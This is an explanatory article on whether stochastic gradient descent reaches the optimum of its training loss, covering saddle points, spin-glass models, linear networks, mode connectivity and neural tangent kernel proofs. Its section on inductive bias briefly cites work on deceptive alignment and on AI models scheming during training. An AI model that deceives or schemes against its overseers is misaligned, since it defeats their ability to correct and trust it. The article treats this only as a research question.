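# Does stochastic gradient descent reach the optimum of its training objective?

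## What training minimises and what it means to reach the optimum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's outputs on a body of data. Each step uses only local information about how the error would change if the weights moved slightly. The procedure does not guarantee that the final weights are the best ones available. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) called the training problem for deep networks "intractable to solve to global optimality", though they also described the large gains that such networks had brought in speech and image recognition. Whether training reaches the optimum, or gets near enough for practical purposes, matters to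 anyone who wants to predict a trained model's behaviour from its training objective.

### The loss and the update

The training objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data. For a network h with weights w and n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, it is usually an average:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here ℓ scores one answer. For a language model, ℓ is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a reward for its actions, and training aims to maximise that reward. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so the same terms apply to both.

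The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all n examples is expensive, and SGD estimates it from a random batch B of m examples:

w_new = w − η · (1/m) · Σ_{i in B} ∇ℓᵢ(w)

Here ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the step size, or learning rate. A batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any particular batch gives some error. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write SGD as ordinary gradient descent plus a noise term with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/m, where m is the batch size. The update multiplies that noise by η, so larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier. Adam, a widely used variant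 of SGD, gives each weight its own effective step size, computed from running averages of that weight's recent gradients and their squares.

### Where descent can come to rest

For a general loss, the standard guarantee is only that training passes through a point where the loss is nearly flat. According to Kakade's *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*, after k updates, gradient descent with a suitable step size has visited some point where the squared length of the gradient is at most of order 1/k. For SGD with a suitably shrinking step size, the bound is of order 1/√k. Kakade adds that it is computationally hard to tell what kind of flat point this is.

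The optimum may be a global minimum, where the loss is the lowest possible for any setting of the network's weights, or a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum can also be global. It is a bad local minimum if a distant setting has clearly lower loss, and plain descent with small steps will never leave it.

At a saddle point the slope is zero too, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. Moving the two weights in the same direction lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. Descent that starts exactly at zero never moves, which is one reason engineers start networks from small random weights. Descent that starts near zero escapes, but slowly at first because the slopes there are tiny.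 The loss curve then shows a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. A nearly flat slope or a bad local minimum produces a similar plateau, so it is hard to tell the cause during training.

Some losses have no global minimum. The function log(1 + e^(−w)), the loss of a one-weight classifier on an example that it gets right, keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero. Zero is its infimum, the greatest lower bound of its values. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved in *SAD Neural Networks* that the same can happen in larger networks. If the activation function is one of the common smooth ones, the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and data set are large enough, the loss has infimum zero and no weights attain it. The weights must then grow towards infinity as the loss approaches zero. A minimum does exist if the loss includes a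 penalty on the squared size of the weights, as it often does in practice. It is therefore safer to ask about the optimisation gap, the difference between the loss that training reaches and the infimum, which equals the minimum where one exists. A run has stalled if it stops improving within its budget while this gap is still above zero.

### A loss with two valleys

A loss with a single weight shows most of this at once. Take

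L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

The slope of the loss is 4w³ − 4w + 0.3. At w = 0.5 the slope is −1.2, so descent moves right. With a step size of 0.05, the next value is 0.56, then about 0.62, and the run ends near w = 0.96 with a loss of about 0.29. At w = −0.5 the slope is +1.8, so descent moves left and ends near w = −1.04, the global minimum, with a loss of about −0.31. A local maximum at w ≈ 0.08, where the loss is about 1.01, separates the two minima. The run from 0.5 ends in a local minimum with an optimisation gap of 0.60, and further training at that step size will not close the gap.

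| | Right valley | Left valley |
|---|---|---|
| Position (w) | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| Loss | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| Climb to the ridge | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Curvature (12w² − 4) | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Largest stable step size (2 / curvature) | 0.28 | 0.23 |

A large step size changes the outcome but does not reliably improve it. With η = 0.6, the run from w = 0.5 goes first to 1.22 and then to −0.39, crossing the ridge into the better valley. It jumps across the ridge a few more times, and then the steps grow without limit. With η = 0.25, the run from 0.5 still converges to the worse minimum, while the run from −0.5 ends up oscillating between about −0.83 and −1.16 because the better valley is too sharply curved for a step of that size.

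Noise can also carry the weight over the ridge. The climb out of the right valley is about half the climb out of the left one, so moderate noise of equal strength everywhere would push w out of the right valley sooner, and w would spend most of its time on the left. But the strength of SGD's noise varies from place to place. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a two-valley model in which the noise acts as if it deepened the flatter valley and raised the floor of the sharper one. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also describes sharp minima as typically less stable than broad ones of comparable depth. In the example, the flatter valley is the worse one, so the two effects oppose each other. The formula alone doesn't determine which would be stronger, because it has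 no data behind it to generate the noise.

More noise speeds up escape from a local minimum. But it also spreads out the places where the weights come to rest, so a run is less likely to end close to the global minimum, as the calculation in *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) shows. Engineers commonly deal with this by starting with a large step size and shrinking it later.

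*An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) offers an explanation of why that schedule can work. It shows that SGD behaves approximately like plain gradient descent on a smoothed loss, in which the value at each point is an average over the noise around it. This averaging removes narrow valleys. In the example, averaging over bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 removes the right valley and leaves a single minimum near w = −0.61. That is a poor place to stop, with a true loss of about 0.21, but it lies on the correct side of the ridge, and descent from there with small steps and little noise leads to w = −1.04. Their argument requires the smoothed loss to slope down towards the desired solution from everywhere that matters, and they warn that this solution need not be the global minimum of the original loss. With too much noise, SGD becomes a random walk.

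### Training loss, expected loss and intended behaviour

So far, "best" has meant the lowest value of the training objective. This objective is different from both the loss on new data and the designers' actual goal.

Bottou and colleagues use the example of a program that decides whether a document is about politics. The training loss is measured on the n labelled documents that the engineers collected. The expected loss is the average over all the documents the program might be given, each weighted by how often it occurs. A program that memorised every training document and guessed on the rest would have a perfect training score but could still have a poor expected loss. Stopping training before it reaches the minimum of the training loss often gives a better expected loss, so falling short of the optimum is not always a defect. The distinction between the two losses narrows when every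 batch consists of examples the network has never seen, because the batch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss.

A model that reaches the optimum of its training objective may still not behave as intended. Suppose the people who labelled the documents ticked "politics" whenever a famous politician's name appeared. A classifier with the lowest possible expected loss would copy that habit, on new documents as well as old ones. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Even with careful labels, the training objective differs from what the engineers care about. They want few mistakes, but a count of mistakes changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so they train on a smooth substitute. Whether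 SGD reaches the optimum is a question about that substitute.

### Five premises in one claim

Discussions of advanced AI often include some version of the argument that training will find the best solution because the network has the right components. Part of the argument's appeal comes from work on small networks. The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* recounts how Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder). The network first memorised its training examples and much later switched to a general method. The circuits for the general method had begun to form almost at the start, which suggests that the gradient pointed partly towards it all along. Extending this finding from one arithmetic task to the general claim requires five premises, each of which can be false even if the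 others are true.

1. *Representability.* Some setting of the network's weights implements the solution. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, treats this as a question about the choice of model class, separate from whether training finds the best member of that class.
2. *Optimality.* No other setting has a lower loss. This premise fails when "best" means best by the designers' lights and the loss ranks something else higher, as with the careless labels.
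3. *Reachability.* A downhill route leads to the solution from the starting weights. In the two-valley example the premise holds for a start at −0.5 and fails for a start at 0.5, though the loss is the same function in both cases. Noise and large steps can sometimes stand in for a route.
4. *Budget.* Training runs long enough to travel the route. Furman and colleagues show how far this can come apart from reachability. In the class of multilinear networks that they study, a path that never rises leads from every non-optimal point to strictly lower loss, and yet the class contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.
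5. *Uniqueness.* No different solution scores equally well.

The modular-addition result bears mainly on reachability. Uniqueness is the easiest premise to overlook, because the loss doesn't show when it fails. Without the term 0.3w, the two valleys in the example are equally deep, with minima at −1 and 1 where the loss is exactly zero. Small steps then lead to a global minimum from every start except the top of the ridge, but the loss no longer determines which one.

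Something else must determine which solution training reaches. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* gives the example of a preference for simpler models. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. These details include the optimiser, the order of the data and the seed, which is the number that fixes a run's random choices. A process that always picked the simplest of the equally good solutions would have a strong inductive bias and no path dependence. In the example without the tilt, the solution depends entirely on the sign of the starting weight.

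People disagree about how much attention the path SGD takes deserves. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, grants that arguments about the path may be irrelevant if SGD will "find a way" to the kind of model it favours.

### Two positions

One position is that training reaches the optimum, or comes so close that the difference does not matter. Mathematical support for this includes a proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) that SGD can find global minima of the training objective in polynomial time when the network is sufficiently overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit every training example. People who hold this position can predict a trained model's behaviour by asking which behaviour would score best.

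The other position is that training can stop short of the optimum. One supporting paper, *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024), proves that Adam and SGD fail to converge to global minimisers when training deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. People who hold this position think a prediction should take account of where training started and how it proceeded, as well as which end point has the lowest loss.

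## The case that large networks have no bad local minima

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, few researchers would have expected a neural network to reach the optimum of its training objective. The small networks they used trained unreliably. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that multilayer networks earned a reputation for being finicky, which helped turn the field towards methods with convex losses, such as kernel machines and boosting. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also global. Researchers also had theoretical reasons for doubt. Finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time in every case, and in 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard. Kawaguchi (2016) writes in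 *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that such worries played a major role in shrinking the field.

Researchers began to worry less about bad local minima before they had a theory for why, because they noticed that repeated runs of SGD on larger networks gave very similar performance. There seemed to be many local minima, but it hardly mattered which one a run found. The explanation that became popular is that in the high-dimensional loss surface of a large network, almost every flat point with a high loss has some direction leading down, and the points with no way down have a loss close to the global minimum.

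### Counting curvatures

The shape of the loss around a flat point depends on its curvatures. A network with d weights has d of them, one for each of d perpendicular directions. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If all d curvatures are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. If each curvature were positive with probability one half, independently of the rest, a flat point would be a minimum with probability 2^−d. That is about 1 in 1,000 for ten weights and 1 in 10^30 for a hundred, and language models have billions of weights.

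The curvatures are not independent, however, because they all come from one matrix. In a symmetric two-by-two matrix with random, normally distributed entries, where the off-diagonal entry has half the variance of the others, both eigenvalues are positive about 15% of the time. Coin tossing would give 25%. This dependence makes minima even rarer. But the curvatures also depend on the loss, which makes minima more likely near the bottom. At a global minimum no curvature is negative, however many weights there are, whereas coin tossing would make such a point practically impossible in a large network.

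Another weakness is that descent leads to minima, however rare they are, rather than to flat points chosen at random. Suppose a loss has 100 weights and is the sum of 100 copies of the two-valley loss from the previous section, one for each weight. Each weight has two minima and one maximum, so there are 3^100 flat points, of which 2^100 are minima. Only about 2 or 3 flat points in 10^18 are minima, but descent from almost any start ends in one. With starting weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 46 of the 100 weights end in the worse valley. The optimisation gap is then about 28, nearly half the difference in loss between the best and worst minima. Training goes badly here even though minima are exponentially rare, so the counting argument also needs the premise that minima have close to the lowest possible loss.

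### Saddle points at high loss

Physicists had derived something like that premise for random functions. Bray and Dean showed in 2007 that, for a random Gaussian function of many variables, the curvatures at a flat point follow a semicircular distribution whose position depends on the height of the point. At the global minimum, all the curvatures are positive. At greater heights, the semicircle shifts toward negative values, so more of the curvatures are negative. Flat points that depart from this pattern become exponentially rarer as the number of variables grows, so a local minimum far above the global one is very unlikely.

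A network's loss depends on real data and on how the layers fit together, so it is not a random Gaussian function. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested whether the pattern still holds for networks. They trained small networks on shrunken versions of two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and searched for flat points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting from slightly perturbed points along training runs and half from points near random weights. At each flat point they recorded the loss and the fraction of negative curvatures.

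The two quantities rose together along a fairly tight curve, as the theory implies. The curvatures did not follow a semicircle, and a large share of them were close to zero, so the surroundings were nearly flat in many directions. This is decent evidence for the qualitative pattern in small networks, but weaker evidence about all flat points, since the searches found only those near where they started.

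Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points can still make training difficult. Near a saddle, the step that gradient descent takes in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, so weak downward curvature produces a long plateau. They trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce its input images, and SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they switched to a method that divides the slope in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. A small recurrent network for predicting text one character at a time behaved similarly. In both cases SGD had stalled at an error well above what the same network could reach, although the cause was probably not a local minimum.

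### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the pattern from the structure of the network. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input, multiplied by the weights along the way, if all the units on it are switched on, and nothing otherwise. Under certain assumptions, the loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. The assumptions are strong:

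- Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network many paths share one input.
- Every path is on with the same probability, independently of the data.
- Many weights are redundant, and the distinct values that remain are spread evenly over the network.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Mathematicians had already worked out where the flat points of a spherical spin glass lie. If Λ measures the size of the network and H is its number of layers, then almost all flat points above the level −Λ·E∞, where E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H), have many downward directions. The local minima lie in a band between that level and the global minimum, at about −Λ·E₀. For three layers, E∞ is 1.63 and E₀ is 1.66, so all the minima are within about 1.5% of the best value, measured from the average loss of a random setting of the weights. For ten layers, E∞ is 1.90 and E₀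 is 2.14, so the band is 11% deep. Even within the model, then, the guarantee that local minima are close to the global minimum is weaker for deeper networks.

The model does not imply that training finds the global minimum. To get from one minimum in the band to a better one, descent would have to climb a barrier that grows with the size of the network, which takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD reaches the band and stays there. They regarded the global minimum as irrelevant in practice because reaching it often leads to overfitting, where the network fits the training examples well but fits new data worse.

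Their experiment used 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, trained from random starts on shrunken MNIST digits. Final losses varied widely among small networks and less among larger ones, even after rescaling to make the sizes comparable. For networks of up to 100 hidden units, they also computed the curvature where training ended and found minima or saddles with very few downward directions. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so in larger networks a slightly lower training loss was less predictive of performance on new images.

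The main comparison used test losses, and nobody knew the global minimum of the training loss for any of the networks. The experiment therefore shows that large networks reach similar test losses, but it does not measure the optimisation gap, since the runs could all have ended some way above the global minimum.

The derivation has held up less well than the observation. Kawaguchi pointed out that when all the assumptions are combined, the loss no longer depends on the labels. The nonlinearity disappears too. Choromanska and colleagues had called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and later presented removing them as an open problem. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation beyond ReLU units and described the original assumptions as "very strong". *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces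 of neural networks* (2023) reports that more recent work has stopped trying to derive an explicit link between networks and spin glasses. Researchers now use spin-glass-like functions as a convenient setting for studying descent in many dimensions.

### Linear networks

The claim has been proved for linear networks. These have no activation function, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A linear network can therefore compute only a linear function of its input, however many layers it has. The loss is still non-convex, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

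The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. It multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and if the input and the correct output are both 1, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

This is half the loss used as the saddle example in the previous section. Its slopes are −w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and −w₁(1 − w₁w₂). Both are zero only when w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero and the minimum is global, or when both weights are zero. The point at zero is the saddle, with curvature +1 along the line w₁ = −w₂ and −1 along the line w₁ = w₂, so every local minimum is global.

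The weights take a short time to leave the saddle. If both start at a small value ε, they stay equal, and for small steps their common value w grows at the rate w(1 − w²). While w is small, it grows exponentially, as w ≈ ε·eᵗ, where t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The weights therefore leave the neighbourhood of zero after a time of about ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 that is 4.6, or about 460 updates at a step size of 0.01. By then w is about 0.71 and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.125. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle only doubles the time, to 9.2.

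Kawaguchi proved the general version for linear networks of any depth and layer widths, trained with squared loss. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. The proof assumes mild conditions on the data, namely that certain data matrices have full rank, that one of them has distinct eigenvalues, and that the output has no more components than the input. The result settled a conjecture that Baldi and Hornik published in 1989.

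In linear networks with one hidden layer, every saddle has at least one direction of negative curvature, but with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have none. Adding a third weight to the example gives L = ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)², and all three curvatures are zero when the weights are zero. The loss still falls if all three weights increase together, but when they share a small value w, they grow only at the rate w². Escaping from a starting value of ε = 0.01 takes about 1/ε = 100 units of time, compared with 4.6 for two weights. Starting a hundred times closer to zero increases the time to 10,000. Depth therefore creates no bad local minima in linear networks, but it can make plateaus much longer.

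Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by keeping two of the spin-glass assumptions, that each path is on with the same probability and that whether it is on does not depend on the inputs or the weights. Averaging over which paths are on makes the network linear again. In a real ReLU network the inputs and weights determine which units are on, so we can conclude little from this result about ordinary training. Other researchers have constructed nonlinear networks that have bad local minima.

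### Getting away from saddle points

If saddles are the main obstacle, the case for SGD also depends on descent getting past them. In the two-weight example, descent that starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂ goes straight to the saddle, while descent with small steps from any other point eventually moves away from it. A random starting point has probability zero of being on that line.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, meaning a saddle with at least one direction of negative curvature. The step size must be below 1/K, where K bounds how fast the gradient can change from place to place. Near a strict saddle, the points from which descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume.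 With steps this small, each update is a smooth and reversible map, so the starting points that reach this surface after any number of updates also have zero volume. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that are not isolated points.

The theorem does not cover saddles that are not strict, like the one in the three-weight example, and it does not limit how long escape takes. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a smooth function of d variables on which descent passes d saddles in a row before it reaches a minimum. While descent is near one saddle, its position drifts closer to the line that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. If the first escape took 10 steps and the factor were 2, the twentieth would take about 5 million.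 The total time is exponential in d, even from an ordinary random start. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found that escape can take exponential time with only two variables.

Adding a little noise lets gradient descent escape saddles quickly. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied a version of gradient descent that moves the weights by a small random amount when the slope is very small and it has not made such a move recently. The starting points from which descent would stay stuck near a saddle form a thin band, and a random push is very unlikely to land inside it. The method reaches a point that is nearly flat and has no strongly negative curvature. The bound on the number of steps grows only with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights, so going from a million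 weights to a billion multiplies it by about five at most. On the function that Du and colleagues constructed, this method needs only polynomial time.

The guarantees in these theorems require noise in every direction, and Lee and colleagues remark that the noise from SGD's random batches often lacks this property. The function with d saddles is also artificial and did not come from training a network. On balance, the results make it unlikely that a strict saddle would trap SGD forever, but they don't establish how long a plateau lasts in a given network.

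All of these theorems guarantee only convergence to a local minimum. For some problems, such as matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and certain kinds of tensor decomposition, other researchers have proved that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, so escaping the saddles is enough to reach the optimum. For ordinary deep networks, the evidence for these properties is still the random-function analogy and experiments.

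### Noise as smoothing

A further argument allows that bad local minima exist and tries to show that SGD does not stay in them. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan's account of SGD as descent on a smoothed loss, which came up in the previous section, belongs here. The exact form of their condition on the smoothed loss f̄ is called one-point convexity. For a target x* and every relevant point y, it requires that

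⟨−∇f̄(y), x* − y⟩ ≥ c·‖x* − y‖²

The left side multiplies the downhill slope by the direction to the target x*, and c is a positive constant. Where the condition holds, SGD has a probability of at least one half of getting close to x* and staying near it for a long time.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked the condition on two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet with about 1.2 million weights and a 100-layer DenseNet with about 0.8 million. At the start of each of 300 passes through the data, they compared the downhill direction with the direction to the final weights. The two directions had a positive inner product every time, except early in DenseNet's training on CIFAR-10. The same held at random points near the training path.

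This test is partly circular, because the run itself produced the target. To address this, the researchers trained much smaller versions, with about 10,000 weights, in 50 runs that shared their first ten passes and then used different seeds. The runs ended far apart, but at almost any stage of any run, the downhill direction pointed partly towards the end point of every other run. There were 2 exceptions in 343,000 comparisons for ResNet and about 0.1% for DenseNet. The loss seems to have had a common slope over the whole region that the runs crossed. VGG did not show this pattern, which may be why ResNet and DenseNet are slightly easier to train.

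One of their other findings counts against the strong form of the landscape claim. They trained with a large step size, then cut it at different times and let each copy settle. Copies that had spent longer at the large step size settled at lower training losses and further from the starting weights. The same run could therefore reach minima of different quality, depending on when the step size was cut. This suggests that good results which the landscape argument attributes to the number of dimensions are partly due to the engineers' choice of step size. These networks are also tiny compared with current language models, and the condition remains unproven for deep networks in general.

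### Low-loss paths between trained networks

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler and colleagues studied separately trained copies of a network. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) summarises their result: a simple path through weight space joins two such copies, and the training error stays low along it. The places where training ends are therefore not valleys with walls on all sides, as local minima are usually pictured. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks.

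The two-weight network suggests how this can happen. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. The loss rises to about 0.16 halfway along the straight line between them, but it stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which also connects them. Large networks have far more weights to trade off in this way, and different runs often find solutions in the same connected region of low loss.

That is good evidence against the early-1990s fear that each run ends in a separate minimum whose loss is a matter of luck. It is much weaker evidence that the solutions found have the lowest possible loss. A level path can join two equally poor solutions as easily as two perfect ones, and the researchers looked for paths only between networks that training had already found, so they would have missed a solution with a clearly lower loss that no run reaches. Good minima also don't have to be connected.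 In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both global minima, but any path between them must pass through a point where one of the weights is zero, where the loss is ½.

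## Proofs that gradient descent fits the training data in very wide networks

Arguments about the shape of the loss do not settle whether an ordinary nonlinear network reaches its lowest possible loss. When the network has far more weights than training examples, researchers can test this directly by training it. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so a run that brings the training loss close to zero is also close to the lowest possible loss.

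Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that SGD fits the training data even when the labels are unrelated to the images. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten classes, then trained standard image networks on the result. They kept the rest of the training the same, including the step sizes. The table gives their results without data augmentation or any penalty on large weights.

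| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100% / 86% | 100% / 10% |
| Small Alexnet | 1.39 | 100% / 76% | 99.8% / 10% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 | 100% / 52% | 100% / 10% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 | 100% / 51% | 99.3% / 11% |

The networks trained on random labels memorised the training set almost perfectly, though they did no better than chance on new images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. It got about 61,000 images wrong, but Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for random labels and thought that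 doing so might close the gap. The small Alexnet did not converge on random labels once they added a penalty on large weights.

The networks in the table are large enough to fit their training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs of dimension d. For their CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, and every network in the table has more than ten times as many. But the existence of such weights doesn't explain why SGD finds them.

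### Why the loss falls to zero

Most of the proofs rest on one short calculation. Take a network with a single output and squared-error loss. Let r be the list of its n errors, rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ, so that L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix with one row per example and one column per weight, whose entries are the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is then Jᵀr. Gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights at the rate −Jᵀr, so the errors change at the rate

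dr/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr

The n-by-n matrix K = JJᵀ is a kernel, a table of similarities between examples. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects the output on example j also moves the output on example i. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −rᵀKr ≤ −λ‖r‖² = −2λL

As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays at or above some positive λ, the loss at time t is at most L(0)·e^(−2λt).

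The quantity rᵀKr is also the squared length of the gradient, so the calculation uses only the inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Wherever this condition holds, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no local minima or saddle points with positive loss. The condition does not require the loss to be convex.

The two-weight network from the previous section, with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², illustrates this. Its kernel is the single number w₁² + w₂². Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so from a start at (2, 0) the kernel never falls below 4, and the loss is at most ½·e^(−8t) even though it is not convex. By t = 1 the loss is below 0.0002, and the weights approach about (2.06, 0.49). At (0.01, 0.01) the kernel is only 0.0002, so descent from there begins with a plateau.

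λ can be positive only if the network has at least as many weights as training examples and no two examples are identical. Two identical images give two identical rows of J, which makes λ zero. It should be zero in this case, because no network can fit both images if their labels differ.

### How width keeps the kernel steady

K depends on the weights, so in general it changes during training, and λ could shrink to zero before the loss does. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, K depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and not on their random draw. They named it the neural tangent kernel. They also proved that it is positive definite, so that λ is above zero, when the inputs lie on a sphere and the activation function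 is not a polynomial. Training then follows a descent on a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, although it remains non-convex in the weights. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) counts this theory among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train, and reports similar results for other architectures.

Real networks have finite width. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a finite version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units:

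f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ · x)

The weights wᵣ start as random draws from a normal distribution, the output weights aᵣ are randomly +1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵣ. The inputs have length 1, and no two are parallel. Kᵢⱼ is xᵢ · xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are switched on for both examples, so K changes only when units switch on or off.

Few units switch. Because of the factor 1/√m, the slope of the loss with respect to any one unit's weights is of order 1/√m. The errors shrink exponentially, so the total distance that a unit's weights travel is also of order 1/√m. A unit can switch on example i only if wᵣ · xᵢ started closer to zero than this distance. For a distance R, the probability of that is less than 0.8R, so nearly all units in a very wide network keep their on-off pattern. The output can still change enough to fit the data, because m units each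 contribute a change of order 1/m.

The three claims in this argument depend on each other. The errors shrink exponentially if K stays near its starting value, K stays near its starting value if the units barely move, and the units barely move if the errors shrink exponentially. This isn't circular because all three claims hold at the start, and if m is large enough, none of them can be the first to fail.

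The theorem requires the width m to be of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The loss then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), with probability at least 1 − δ. Du and colleagues also proved a version for finite steps. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ is about 10^28, and the other factors increase the required width further. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected that sharper ones would reduce the width, so the figure mainly reflects the method of proof. Still, the theorem does not explain how Zhang and colleagues fitted 99.3% of 50,000 random labels with 512 hidden units.

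Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof for SGD, which supports the optimistic position in the first section, covers deep networks. It requires the width to be polynomial in the number of examples and the number of layers.

### Lazy training and the mean-field alternative

Another objection is that a network trained this way barely learns features, the patterns in the input that its hidden units respond to. When the weights stay near their starting values, the network fits the data by recombining the random features it started with, and it behaves like a fixed kernel method. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach studied this as "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019).

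Laziness depends on the scale of the output as well as the width of the network. If a network's output is zero at the start and we multiply its output function by 100, every slope in J also grows by a factor of 100, so the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same outputs. The 1/√m in the formula above has a similar effect, since it lets a wide network change its output while each unit moves very little.

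Jacot and colleagues note that the change in any one hidden unit shrinks as the layer gets wider, but the changes add up to a significant effect, and the lower layers do contribute to the fit. Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how well a fixed kernel can perform. On CIFAR-10, a standard kernel applied to raw pixels had a test error of 46%, about the same as their fully connected networks. With 32,000 random image filters in front of it, the error was 17%, compared with 14% for the small Inception network. These were not tangent kernels, and CIFAR-10 is an easy task by current standards. Still, the results suggest that fixed features can account for much of a network's performance on such a task, while learned features account for some of the rest.

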